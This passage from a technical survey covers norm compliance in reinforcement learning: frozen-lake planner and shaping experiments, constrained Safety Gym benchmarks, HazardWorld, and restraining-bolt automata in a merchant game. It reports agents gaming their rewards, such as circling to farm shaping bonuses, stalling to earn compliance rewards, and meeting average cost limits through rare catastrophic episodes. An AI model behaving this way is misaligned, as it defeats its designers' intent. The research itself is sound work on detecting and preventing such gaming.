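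The most surprising result is on 8x8_A, where meetings rose from 0.07 to 0.50 per episode with both sets of norms in force and the traverser norms ranked higher. The route with the fewest holes evidently runs through the part of the map where the traverser crosses cracked ice, which the safe-area norms do not treat as a danger. The tile ahead is empty at planning time, so the plan appears to obey the traverser norms, and the safe-area norms determine the route. If each meeting broke the ice, meetings account for 50 of the 57 failures per 100 episodes. A similar reversal occurred on 7x4_B, with 0.53 meetings per episode when the traverser norms ranked first and 0.14 when the safe-area norms did.

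### Presents, conflicts and rewordings

The planner's private bonus of 30 points per present can lead the agent into danger. On 7x4_D, which has three presents, a ban on taking them raised the return from 0.23 to 0.54. The agents stopped making detours past the holes and took no presents.

On 8x8_B, the duty to collect presents competes with the safe-area norms. With `missedPresents` at level 2, below the duty to return, the agents had a return of 0.83 and missed about two of the three presents. At level 3, equal to the duty to return, they missed 1.44 on average, but departures from the safe area doubled, from 1.73 to 3.51. The return also fell to 0.60, which means 23 fewer successes per 100 episodes.

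On this map, when the duty to collect presents was the only added norm, the agents missed more of them than without it (1.32 instead of 0.64), at almost the same return. This makes little sense, and Schmitt doesn't explain it. It would be worth repeating the run before drawing conclusions from it.

Schmitt also tested norms that directly contradict each other. On a three-by-three map with one present, agents forbidden to take it took it in 1% of episodes, agents told to collect it in 84%, and agents given both norms in 85%. Because the two norms had equal levels, the 30 points for the present decided the outcome. On another small map, 4x4_C, four ways of weighing violations against points gave returns between 0.56 and 0.58. The choice of method can in principle reverse an agent's behaviour, but not on a map where the same route is best under every method.

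Rewording the norms made no difference either. Schmitt wrote each of two progress norms as an obligation or a prohibition, and the returns stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 across all four combinations. He also tried to reproduce Ross's paradox, in which standard deontic logic derives an obligation to "post the letter or burn it" from an obligation to "post the letter". The planner derived no such unwanted obligation, and the return was 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary version.

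Removing the goal norm had a much larger effect. On 8x8_B, agents trained without it, and with the planner choosing at every step, had the fewest departures from the safe area (0.75) and the fewest failures to return to it (0.14) of any agents on that map. But they reached the goal in only 31% of episodes. Many circled among safe tiles, so a low violation count may mean only that the agent has stopped pursuing its task.

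### Blocking and replacing moves

The last group of experiments adds separate enforcement methods to the planner's guidance. A *guardrail* looks one step ahead and allows only the moves with the fewest expected violations. *Policy fixing* checks the next few moves of the learned policy and, if it finds a violation, calls the planner to replace the next move. Schmitt adapted this method from Adam and Eiter but used the incomplete planning model. *Reward shaping* changes the rewards, based only on the current situation in one version and on the history of violations in another.

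The table compares agents before and after enforcement. On 7x4_B, the enforced norms were reaching the goal and the two contrary-to-duty norms, which include returning to the safe area. On 8x8_A, they were all of the traverser and safe-area norms. The 8x8_A experiments did not include situation-based shaping.

| Method | 7x4_B: return | 7x4_B: departures | 7x4_B: failures to return | 8x8_A: return | 8x8_A: meetings with traverser |
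|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 0.51 → 0.11 | 2.52 → 5.51 | 1.70 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Policy fixing | 0.52 → 0.09 | 2.57 → 2.88 | 1.73 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.49 |
| Shaping by situation | 0.52 → 0.53 | 2.52 → 2.76 | 1.72 → 1.79 | – | – |
| Shaping by history | 0.50 → 0.55 | 2.56 → 3.36 | 1.67 → 1.87 | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.22 |

On 7x4_B, the guardrail enforced the duty to return but not the duty to stay, so an agent could leave any number of times if it came straight back. Departures more than doubled, and cumulative reward fell sharply. In a related run, Schmitt saw the agent stall in front of the area the traverser patrols.

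When the guardrail on 8x8_A also covered leaving the safe area, departures fell from 0.68 to 0.36 and failures to return from 0.12 to 0.03, with almost no loss of reward. Adding another norm, for moving towards the goal, raised failures to return to 0.63. The guardrail counts violations without planning ahead, so if an agent is outside the safe area, a step back to safety that leads away from the goal may count as no better than another unsafe step towards it.

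Policy fixing did badly almost everywhere. On 7x4_B, failures to return fell to 0.30, but the agents reached the goal in only 9% of episodes and met the traverser in about two-thirds. Some of those meetings end the episode on cracked ice, so shorter episodes may partly explain the low count of failures to return. On 4x4_B, fixing was supposed to enforce the traverser norms, but meetings rose from 0.22 to 0.87 per episode. The replacement moves come from the same planner that can't predict where the traverser will go, so these results are weak evidence of how policy fixing would perform with an accurate model.

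### Shaping the reward

Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong thing. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward over and over without arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

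$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $N$ moves, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term depends only on the starting state, so no policy can change it. The other term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Every policy's total reward then changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

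Schmitt's situation-based shaping uses this formula. If $\Phi$ is 1 on safe tiles and 0 on unsafe ones, and the discount factor is 0.99, leaving the safe area gives −1 because the potential drops, and returning gives +0.99. But a second step outside gives 0, which is slightly better than the −0.01 for a step inside the safe area.

Schmitt explains that `didNotReturnToSafeArea` involves two consecutive states, while a potential depends on only one. More precisely, $F$ depends on both $s$ and $s'$, but it has to be a difference between two separately assigned values. Let $a$ be the potential of safe tiles and $b$ that of unsafe ones. A step inside the safe area earns $-(1-\gamma)a$ and a step outside it earns $-(1-\gamma)b$, so remaining outside is worse only if $b > a$. Leaving the safe area earns $\gamma b - a$, which is worse than staying inside only if $b < a$, so no choice of $a$ and $b$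 can discourage both leaving and remaining outside.

The agent recovers even the penalty for leaving when it returns, so the three walks compared earlier, S-U-U-U-S, S-U-U-S-S and S-U-S-U-S, all receive the same discounted total of $0.99^4 - 1 \approx -0.04$. Potential-based shaping can help an agent find the best policy sooner, but it can't make a lawful route better than an unlawful one with a higher original return. On the grid with the forbidden strip, no potential would make the ten-move detour the best route. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes classical shaping as a learning aid that leaves the original objective as the standard of success. Such shaping therefore can't enforce norms that the original objective omits.

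The history-based version replaces $\Phi(s)$ with $\Phi'(h)$, where $h$ is everything that has happened in the episode so far. $\Phi'$ is minus the weighted number of violations, divided by 100 to keep it small relative to the goal reward. This version can express both contrary-to-duty norms, but Schmitt warns that it no longer guarantees the best policy of the original game.

The guarantee can still hold when potentials depend on history, however. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to almost any kind of potential in episodic tasks, under a condition on how the potentials enter the total. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is again to set the final potential to zero, but then the last step cancels every penalty.

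Without that refund, an agent with a weighted violation total of $P$ (after the division by 100) has $\gamma^N P$ subtracted from its return. This subtraction lets the norms influence the agent's behavior, but it also breaks the guarantee. The agent may now choose a route with fewer violations even if it reaches the goal less often. This is a defect only if the designer did not want the norms to outweigh some of the reward.

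The formula's subtraction shrinks as the episode gets longer, to about 37% of $P$ after 100 moves, so an agent that has already broken norms and isn't going to reach the goal does better by delaying the end. Because $\Phi'$ is negative, the formula as printed also gives a tiny bonus of $(1-\gamma)P$ for each step without a new violation, and this bonus is larger for agents with more past violations. Schmitt writes the opposite, that discounting adds a slight punishment to every action.

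Other researchers have tried to turn arbitrary rewards into potentials automatically. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a conversion in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change which policy is best. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training. This protects the original objective, but a norm enforced this way would have no weight in the final reward.

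Situation-based shaping changed little on 7x4_B, as expected from the theory. History-based shaping gave the best return of any method on 8x8_A, 0.74, and nearly halved the number of meetings with the traverser. It has an advantage over the planner because the agent learns from what actually happens, including slips and the traverser's movements. The traverser repeats a fixed path and its position is part of the state, so the table can store where not to go.

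The results were worse on 7x4_B, where both safe-area counts rose under history-based shaping. In another run on that map, with all the traverser and safe-area norms in the planner, meetings fell from 0.46 to 0.14 but departures rose from 4.14 to 6.22. Schmitt's conclusion that agents trained with this method learned all the norms overall is therefore too strong.

An agent can also start training with the norms already reflected in its table of values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose starting values come from a potential makes the same updates as one that receives the matching shaping rewards. The proof covers potentials of single states, but Schmitt expected history-based penalties to behave similarly. On 8x8_A, however, starting values gave returns of 0.52 to 0.59, while shaping gave 0.72 to 0.74. On 7x4_B,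 with all the norms in the planner, starting values did better, with a return of 0.51 against 0.40 and about the same number of meetings. Filling in the table takes one calculation for every action in every state. This is easy on a lake of 64 tiles, but Schmitt notes that it could be unmanageable for a robot with continuously moving joints.

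## Safety Gym and HazardWorld: hazard zones with a limit on violations

A designer who fixes the penalty for a violation learns only after training how many violations result. In most research on safe reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable number of violations, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty. In this literature a violation is a *cost*, usually 1 for every step on which something unsafe happens, so the total cost of an episode is its violation count.

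### A limit instead of a penalty

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a *cost limit* $d$ for each. With one cost function, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost per episode. "Expected" means averaged over many episodes, so the limit says nothing about any single one.

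Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argue that a limit is easier to choose than a penalty. Nobody can tell from the size of a penalty how safe the trained agent will be. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A limit also marks the point at which the system is safe enough and reducing violations further has little value.

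The usual way to solve the problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit back into a penalty but keeps adjusting it. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the current penalty for one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
2. Estimate the policy's average cost per episode.
3. Update the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

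The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, which makes violations less attractive to the agent. Once the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

On the grid with the forbidden strip, the direct route involves one violation and the detour none, and the agent prefers the detour once the penalty exceeds about 0.25. Suppose the limit is 0.5 violations per episode, the step size is 0.1, and the agent finds the best route between updates. The penalty multiplier starts at zero, so the agent walks through the strip. This puts it 0.5 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.05. After six updates the multiplier is 0.30 and the agent takes the detour. It is now 0.5 under the limit, so the multiplier drops to 0.25, just below the threshold, and the agent goes back to the strip. It then changes route at every update. The best policy that meets the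 limit would choose between the two routes at random, with equal probability.

In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) describe a similar oscillation in agents with neural networks and add a second multiplier that never falls. During training, the algorithm samples a few actions close to the one the agent prefers and looks for one with a lower predicted cost. If it finds one, it pulls the policy towards that action, and the second multiplier grows. If the agent later drifts back over the limit, this pull returns at full strength. The clearest difference was on a task where a simulated cheetah must run without exceeding a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25, one standard Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389, while the same algorithm with the extra multiplier had no violations. Another standard Lagrangian agent met the limit on this task, with an average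 cost of 9.9.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot moves around a cluttered floor. The robot is a simple point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged "Doggo". It must reach a goal, press the highlighted button or push a box to a target. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

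The unsafe elements in Safety Gym are hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. A hazard is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive across, and the only consequence is a cost of 1 for each step inside. The ban on hazards is therefore only a norm, whereas a pillar also physically blocks the robot. One visit of 25 steps adds the same total cost as 25 visits of one step, just as the two safe-area norms on the frozen lake add up to the time spent outside the safe area.

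Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit in the experiments was 25, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in violation and still comply. The experiments compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost (PPO and TRPO), a Lagrangian version of each, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over 18 environments, as percentages of PPO's figures. "Excess cost" is how far the trained agent's average cost exceeds the limit, and the last column covers all of training.

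| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. On the level with the most unsafe elements, they kept 13% and 15%. With the Doggo robot they kept 0% and 5%, although Doggo walked well when training ignored cost. Much of their compliance therefore came from giving up the task. CPO earned more but missed the limit in almost every environment, contrary to earlier results. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and warn that they tuned all the algorithms by hand.

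### Later benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium, an extended version that Ji and colleagues released in 2023, is now the most widely used test of its kind, and researchers usually keep the limit of 25. Agents have improved considerably on it. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) reports that the best earlier return within the limit on the car robot's easier goal task was 29.1, or 22.1 among agents that do not plan with a learned model of the environment. The paper's own agent, which has no such model, reached 33.3 with an average cost of 11. On all 16 navigation tasks, it also beat every baseline they ran.

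Broader comparisons still show no single best method. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and tests seven safe-learning methods on it, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but had the highest return among compliant agents in only two. P3O had the highest return among compliant agents in eight combinations but met the limit in only 71%. When agents had to learn from camera images, even an algorithm that ignored cost learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks.

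These rankings are fragile. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three training runs per method, the 95% confidence interval extends about 40% above and below the mean score. Changing one ordinary training parameter more than doubled the return of three methods on a pushing task and moved them past the previous leader.

A limit can also be too strict for a particular method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that with a limit of 20 on every task, returns on the pushing and button tasks fell close to zero for all four methods tested, so the results no longer distinguished the methods. The limit may not be the only cause. Liu and colleagues' agent had a return of 34 and an average cost below 9 on a button task with a limit of 25, though the two button tasks may differ in difficulty.

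### When the average complies and the episode does not

Imagine an agent that runs ten episodes. Nine have no violations and one has 250. The average is 25, so the agent meets a limit of 25. A second agent has 26 violations in every episode and fails. Other measures rank the two differently:

| Measure | Nine episodes with 0, one with 250 | 26 in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 26 |
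| Episodes over 25 | 10% | 100% |
| Average excess over 25 | 22.5 | 1 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 250 | 26 |
| Episodes without violations | 90% | 0% |

Average cost is a sensible measure if the cost represents wear on a machine. But if 250 steps in a hazard zone would destroy the robot and 26 would only scratch it, comparing agents by average cost leads to the wrong choice.

An agent can learn the first pattern because it brings more reward. Suppose that, per episode, a careful policy earns 10 with no violations, a moderate one earns 12 with 25 violations, and a reckless one earns 40 with 250. Using the reckless policy in one episode out of ten and the careful one in the rest earns 13 on average, more than the moderate policy, and averages 25 violations, which is exactly the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that the best solution to a constrained Markov decision process can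 be such a mixture of rare disasters and excessive caution.

They also measured real agents' compliance in individual episodes. On the car's goal task, three agents trained with an ordinary average limit of 25 averaged between 19 and 24 violations per episode. All three complied on average, yet they exceeded 25 violations in 29% to 36% of episodes, and those episodes averaged between 46 and 54.

Their alternative is to limit the average *excess*, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - b)]$, where $C$ is the cost of an episode and $b$ is its budget. A low-cost episode can then no longer make up for a high-cost one. The agent needs to track how much of the budget it has used, so the running total becomes part of the state. The share of episodes over budget fell to 9%, and the return was 33.3, compared with 34.0 to 36.8 under the average limit. A version trained for this one budget went over in only 0.7% of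 episodes, with a return of 30.1. For most purposes that drop in return seems small. The 9% version, however, trains on many budgets, so the designer can change the budget later without retraining.

Other researchers end the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its limit. This caps the number of violations, but the agent never experiences what happens afterward, so it cannot learn a contrary-to-duty norm such as "if you have used up your allowed violations, leave the hazard zone at once". A real robot would also keep operating after its 26th violation. Sauté RL instead shows the agent how many violations it has left. In the *CRAX* tests, one version met even the limit on average violations in only a quarter of cases.

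A constraint can also limit risk directly. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches a set level. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. The agent with one episode of 250 would exceed a limit of 25 on the worst tenth tenfold.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject positive limits where a single violation is a catastrophe. They require zero cost and report the share of episodes with no violations. A zero limit is a problem for the Lagrangian method because the average cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can only rise. In their method, each update aims for a fixed fraction of the cost reduction currently achievable and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. On the point robot's hardest goal task, 68% of their agent's episodes were free of violations, with a return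 of 2.4. A competing method had 88% but a return of −2.5. Their agent's average cost was 18, which is within the usual limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes broke the zero-cost requirement, and those must have averaged about 56 violations each.

An agent trained for one kind of compliance may also do badly under another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety at each step instead of setting a budget for the whole episode. On a button task with the car robot, one version of its agent either exceeded Safety-Gymnasium's cost limit or lost most of its reward.

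All these measures describe the trained agent, but a robot that learns in the real world also does damage while it learns. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost per step over all of training. A run that averages the permitted 0.025 still contains 250,000 violations in ten million steps, the length of their runs with the point and the car. They accept that this average cannot distinguish a steady run from one that swings between safe and dangerous phases. They also note that the algorithms they tested keep no memory of old experience and so must keep violating a norm to keep learning about it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observed that many benchmark studies still compared only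 the return and cost of the final policy.

### HazardWorld: limits written as sentences

In Safety Gym, a programmer writes the cost function. In 2021, Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced HazardWorld, where the agent receives its constraint as an English sentence. Crowd workers wrote 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a version built on Safety Gym. There are three kinds:

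- A *budgetary* constraint limits the number of visits to something. One sentence tells the agent that it has special shoes and can walk on lava up to five times.
- A *relational* constraint sets a distance to keep, such as more than two steps from water.
- A *sequential* constraint begins to apply after an event: "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The sequential kind has the same conditional form as a contrary-to-duty norm, but walking on grass is not itself a violation.

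The grid measures 13 by 13 tiles, and the agent sees the 7 by 7 area around it. It collects balls, boxes and keys while avoiding lava, water or grass, depending on the sentence. Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts. A *constraint interpreter* reads the sentence and the visible tiles, marks the forbidden tiles and estimates how many visits the sentence allows. A separate policy network chooses the move from the visible tiles, these marks, the estimated allowance and a running count of how far the agent has exceeded it.

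In the first stage of training, an agent moves at random, and the interpreter learns from the true costs and limits. In the second, the policy network learns the task with costs supplied by the interpreter. For the final test, the agent gets new maps, sentences it has not seen and a changed reward (a key is worth −3 instead of 3). It can practise the new task, but receives no signal when it breaks the constraint.

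The agent earned up to 11 times the reward of the baselines and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but its absolute scores leave much room for improvement. It could also follow several constraints at once, despite training on one at a time, because the designer can add the interpreter's marks together. In the robot version, an agent that acted at random also had few violations, because it hardly moved.

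"Up to five times" is naturally read as a limit on each episode, but the formal problem limits only the expected discounted cost. An agent that crossed lava fifty times in one episode out of ten, and never in the other nine, could satisfy it. The running count gives the policy network the information it needs to stay within five crossings in each episode, but the training objective does not require it to.

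### One total or separate norms

Safety Gym produces a separate cost signal for each kind of unsafe element, so a designer could set a limit for each. The 2019 experiments combined them into a single signal equal to 1 on any step with at least one violation, so a step on which the robot both stood in a hazard and hit a vase counted once.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent on the car's harder goal task, with separate budgets for time in hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. The table shows the agent's average results at several settings.

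| Budgets (hazards, contact, motion) | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |

The first two agents have almost the same total cost, but one mostly drives through hazards and the other mostly knocks vases about, a difference that isn't visible in the total. The separate counts also show which safety requirements reduce the return most. Relaxing the vase-motion budget raised the return more than relaxing the hazard budget, and relaxing both raised it most. The agent with three budgets of 15 had a higher return and a lower cost than an agent trained on the single total, which had a return of 12.5 and a cost of 17.2.

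A single total also counts one step in a hazard the same as one broken vase, which the designers may not have intended. An agent can then commit more of one violation if it commits fewer of the other. Schmitt's priority levels prevent such trade-offs between levels, and separate limits prevent them between norms. Safe-area norms could also have separate limits, with two departures allowed and no failures to return.

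A single total does simplify the problem, because the designer chooses one limit and the algorithm needs one multiplier and one estimate of future cost. Ten norms with separate limits need ten of each, and there may be no policy that meets all ten limits. The algorithm also learns little from rare violations such as vase contact, where a larger budget alone hardly changed the agent's behaviour. A total is adequate if the violations are similar in kind and harm, such as time spent in identical hazard zones. Even then, logging the separate counts takes almost no effort and shows the designer what the total contains.

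*A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (Westley and Rens, 2025) gives each constraint its own test and its own tolerated probability of violation, but combines the results into a single score. Its example is a taxi that accepts a 10% chance of entering a high-crime area and a 50% chance of driving into a storm. For each action, the method averages the amounts by which the probabilities exceed their tolerances, over all the constraints, and rules the action out if the average is above a threshold. In tests with a simulated taxi, a bank robber game and a balancing pole, the method reduced violations but sometimes also reduced reward.

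However, because of the averaging, adding norms can make the agent less strict about existing ones. An action with a 50% chance of leading the taxi into the high-crime area exceeds its tolerance by 0.4. With two constraints, the average is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 rules the action out. If the designer adds two constraints unrelated to this action, the average falls to 0.1 and the action is allowed.

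## The travelling merchant: punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

The costs in Safety Gym depend only on what the robot is doing at that moment. A norm with a deadline also depends on the past. Suppose a merchant ought to reach the market before sunset and is on the road when the sun goes down. It may be late, or it may already have been to the market and left. The designer has to add a record of earlier events to the agent's state to distinguish the two cases.

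Researchers at TU Wien have built such records from temporal-logic formulas and tested them in a small game about a travelling merchant. They found that an agent rewarded for obeying a norm can learn to waste time, so they penalise violations instead.

### The game

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced the merchant in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and later papers changed some details. The merchant starts at home and crosses a map of cells to a market on the other side. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns a reward for each resource it gathers and another for each one it unloads at the market, but it loses points for unloading anywhere else. It can't step straight back to the cell it just left.

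Bandits attack in some areas. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over its goods. It can also try to escape, but escape always fails in these experiments. The labels record the type of cell, whether the merchant is under attack, whether the sun is down and what the merchant is carrying. Without norms, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through the dangerous areas.

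### Restraining bolts

In Star Wars, a *restraining bolt* is a device that keeps a droid obedient. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applies the name to a method for steering a learning agent with temporal logic. The designer writes one or more formulas and attaches a reward to each. After every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus the reward of each formula that is true of the run so far.

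An ordinary Q-learning agent chooses its action from the current state, which may not show whether such a formula is true. The method fills the gap with an *automaton*, a small machine with a finite number of states:

1. A program translates each formula into an automaton that reads the labels step by step. The automaton is in one of its *accepting* states exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula.
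2. The agent's state now consists of its old state plus the current state of every automaton.
3. After each move, the automata update, and the agent receives the reward of every formula whose automaton is in an accepting state.

For "reach the market before sunset", three automaton states are enough: still on time, arrived, and too late. The combined state of a merchant on the road after dark then depends on whether it has been to the market. The reward depends only on the combined state and the latest move, so the problem is again a Markov decision process. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the best policy for this enlarged process is also best for the original problem.

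The automata make the table larger, since two automata with three states each can turn every original state into nine. In the worst case, an automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula, but the formulas for most norms are short.

The agent needn't perceive the facts that the formulas mention. In one of De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments, an agent playing the video game Breakout had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. It couldn't see the bricks, only the paddle, the ball and the automaton's state, which tracked its progress, and it learned to clear the columns in order. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to serve two party guests exactly one drink and one snack each, with no alcohol for minors. The robot couldn't recognise individual guests, yet it learned a compliant policy after about a minute of simulation.

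De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent satisfies the formulas, even after training, because a designer can write a formula that the agent has no way to satisfy.

In these experiments, an episode ended as soon as the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent could not keep collecting the reward. That rule suits a task the agent has to complete, but not a prohibition such as "never take wood", which the agent satisfies from the first step.

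### Paid for waiting

The formula for obeying the ban on taking wood is $\Box(\mathit{at\_tree} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{extract})$, which means that at every step, if the merchant is at a tree, it does not extract. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so a merchant rewarded for satisfying the formula earns the reward on every step away from trees. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that ought to stop when there are pedestrians at a crossing. If rewarded whenever it satisfied this rule, the car would earn a reward for every moment without pedestrians and might put off reaching its destination.

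*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports that merchants got stuck in cycles for this reason. It also gives an example in which no size of reward for compliance produces the right behaviour. The map has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling one earns 100. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and receives $r$ for each step on which it complies with the ban. The paper compares three policies.

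The lawful merchant fights, extracts the ore and sells it:

$$V_{\text{lawful}} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i$$

The unlawful merchant also extracts and sells the wood, and loses $r$ on the step when it extracts it:

$$V_{\text{wood}} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4$$

The stalling merchant stays where it is and keeps trying to escape. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum, which costs it 50 points:

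$$V_{\text{stall}} = r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}$$

The lawful policy beats the unlawful one if $r\gamma^4 > 50\gamma^4 + 100\gamma^{10}$, which simplifies to

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6.$$

It beats stalling if the five extra steps of reward are worth less than the ore, the sale and the avoided penalty:

$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)}.$$

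With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward works, because it would have to be above 103.14 to stop the merchant from taking the wood and below 59.99 to keep waiting among the bandits less profitable than trading. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward between about 76 and 123 would meet both conditions. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task.

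The algebra is correct, but both bounds depend on assumptions. The lower bound assumes that the merchant loses the reward only on the step when it takes the wood. Strictly, one violation makes an "always" formula false for the rest of the run, so the merchant would lose the reward on all six remaining steps, and any reward above 22.01 would deter it. The upper bound assumes that a merchant that stalls never resumes its journey. If it can make one failed escape attempt and then take the lawful route, it earns $r + \gamma V_{\text{lawful}}$, which is more than $V_{\text{lawful}}$ when $r$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)(50/\gamma^8 + 100)$, or about 21.6.

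With both changes, the reward would have to be above 22.01 and below 21.6, which is still impossible. The gap is so small that a slightly different map could have a solution. The incentive to dawdle, however, is robust to such changes.

The original method can also avoid the problem, because De Giacomo and colleagues allow a formula to mention the end of the episode, so that the agent receives the reward only once, at that point. In this example, a single final reward of more than about 194 would make the lawful policy the best of the three, and waiting would only delay the reward. But a single reward cannot reflect the number of violations, so a merchant that has taken wood from one tree has already lost the reward and has no reason to spare the next.

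### Why no formula is an obligation

The problem with conditional norms is part of an older dispute about whether temporal logic can express norms at all. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) argues that temporal logic may be unsuitable for this, because a merchant that takes wood contradicts the premise "the merchant never takes wood" but not the norm that it ought never to take any.

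Governatori's main example is an imaginary privacy act with three sections. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before looking at it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a firm without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The second section excuses the collection of personal information, but the firm never had permission to collect it, so it has still violated the third. Governatori translated "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", and found a run of this kind that made all his formulas true, as if the firm had complied.

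Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example shows only that this translation is bad, since being permitted to do something does not mean that one will eventually do it. They wrote three ordinary temporal formulas that classify every possible run as fully compliant, excused or violating, and the firm's run is classified as violating.

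Both sides have a point because they want different things. Alechina and colleagues describe which runs comply, while Governatori wants a formula that behaves like an obligation. The 2022 merchant paper contains a short proof that no such formula exists. Suppose a formula $O$ meant "$p$ is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with that obligation. Its negation would mean "$p$ is not obligatory" and should likewise be true of exactly the runs that comply with $p$ not being obligatory.

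If a run complies with the obligation, $O$ is true of it. The negation of $O$, "$p$ is not obligatory", is a permission to do otherwise. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, including this one. The negation of $O$ is therefore also true of this run, which is a contradiction.

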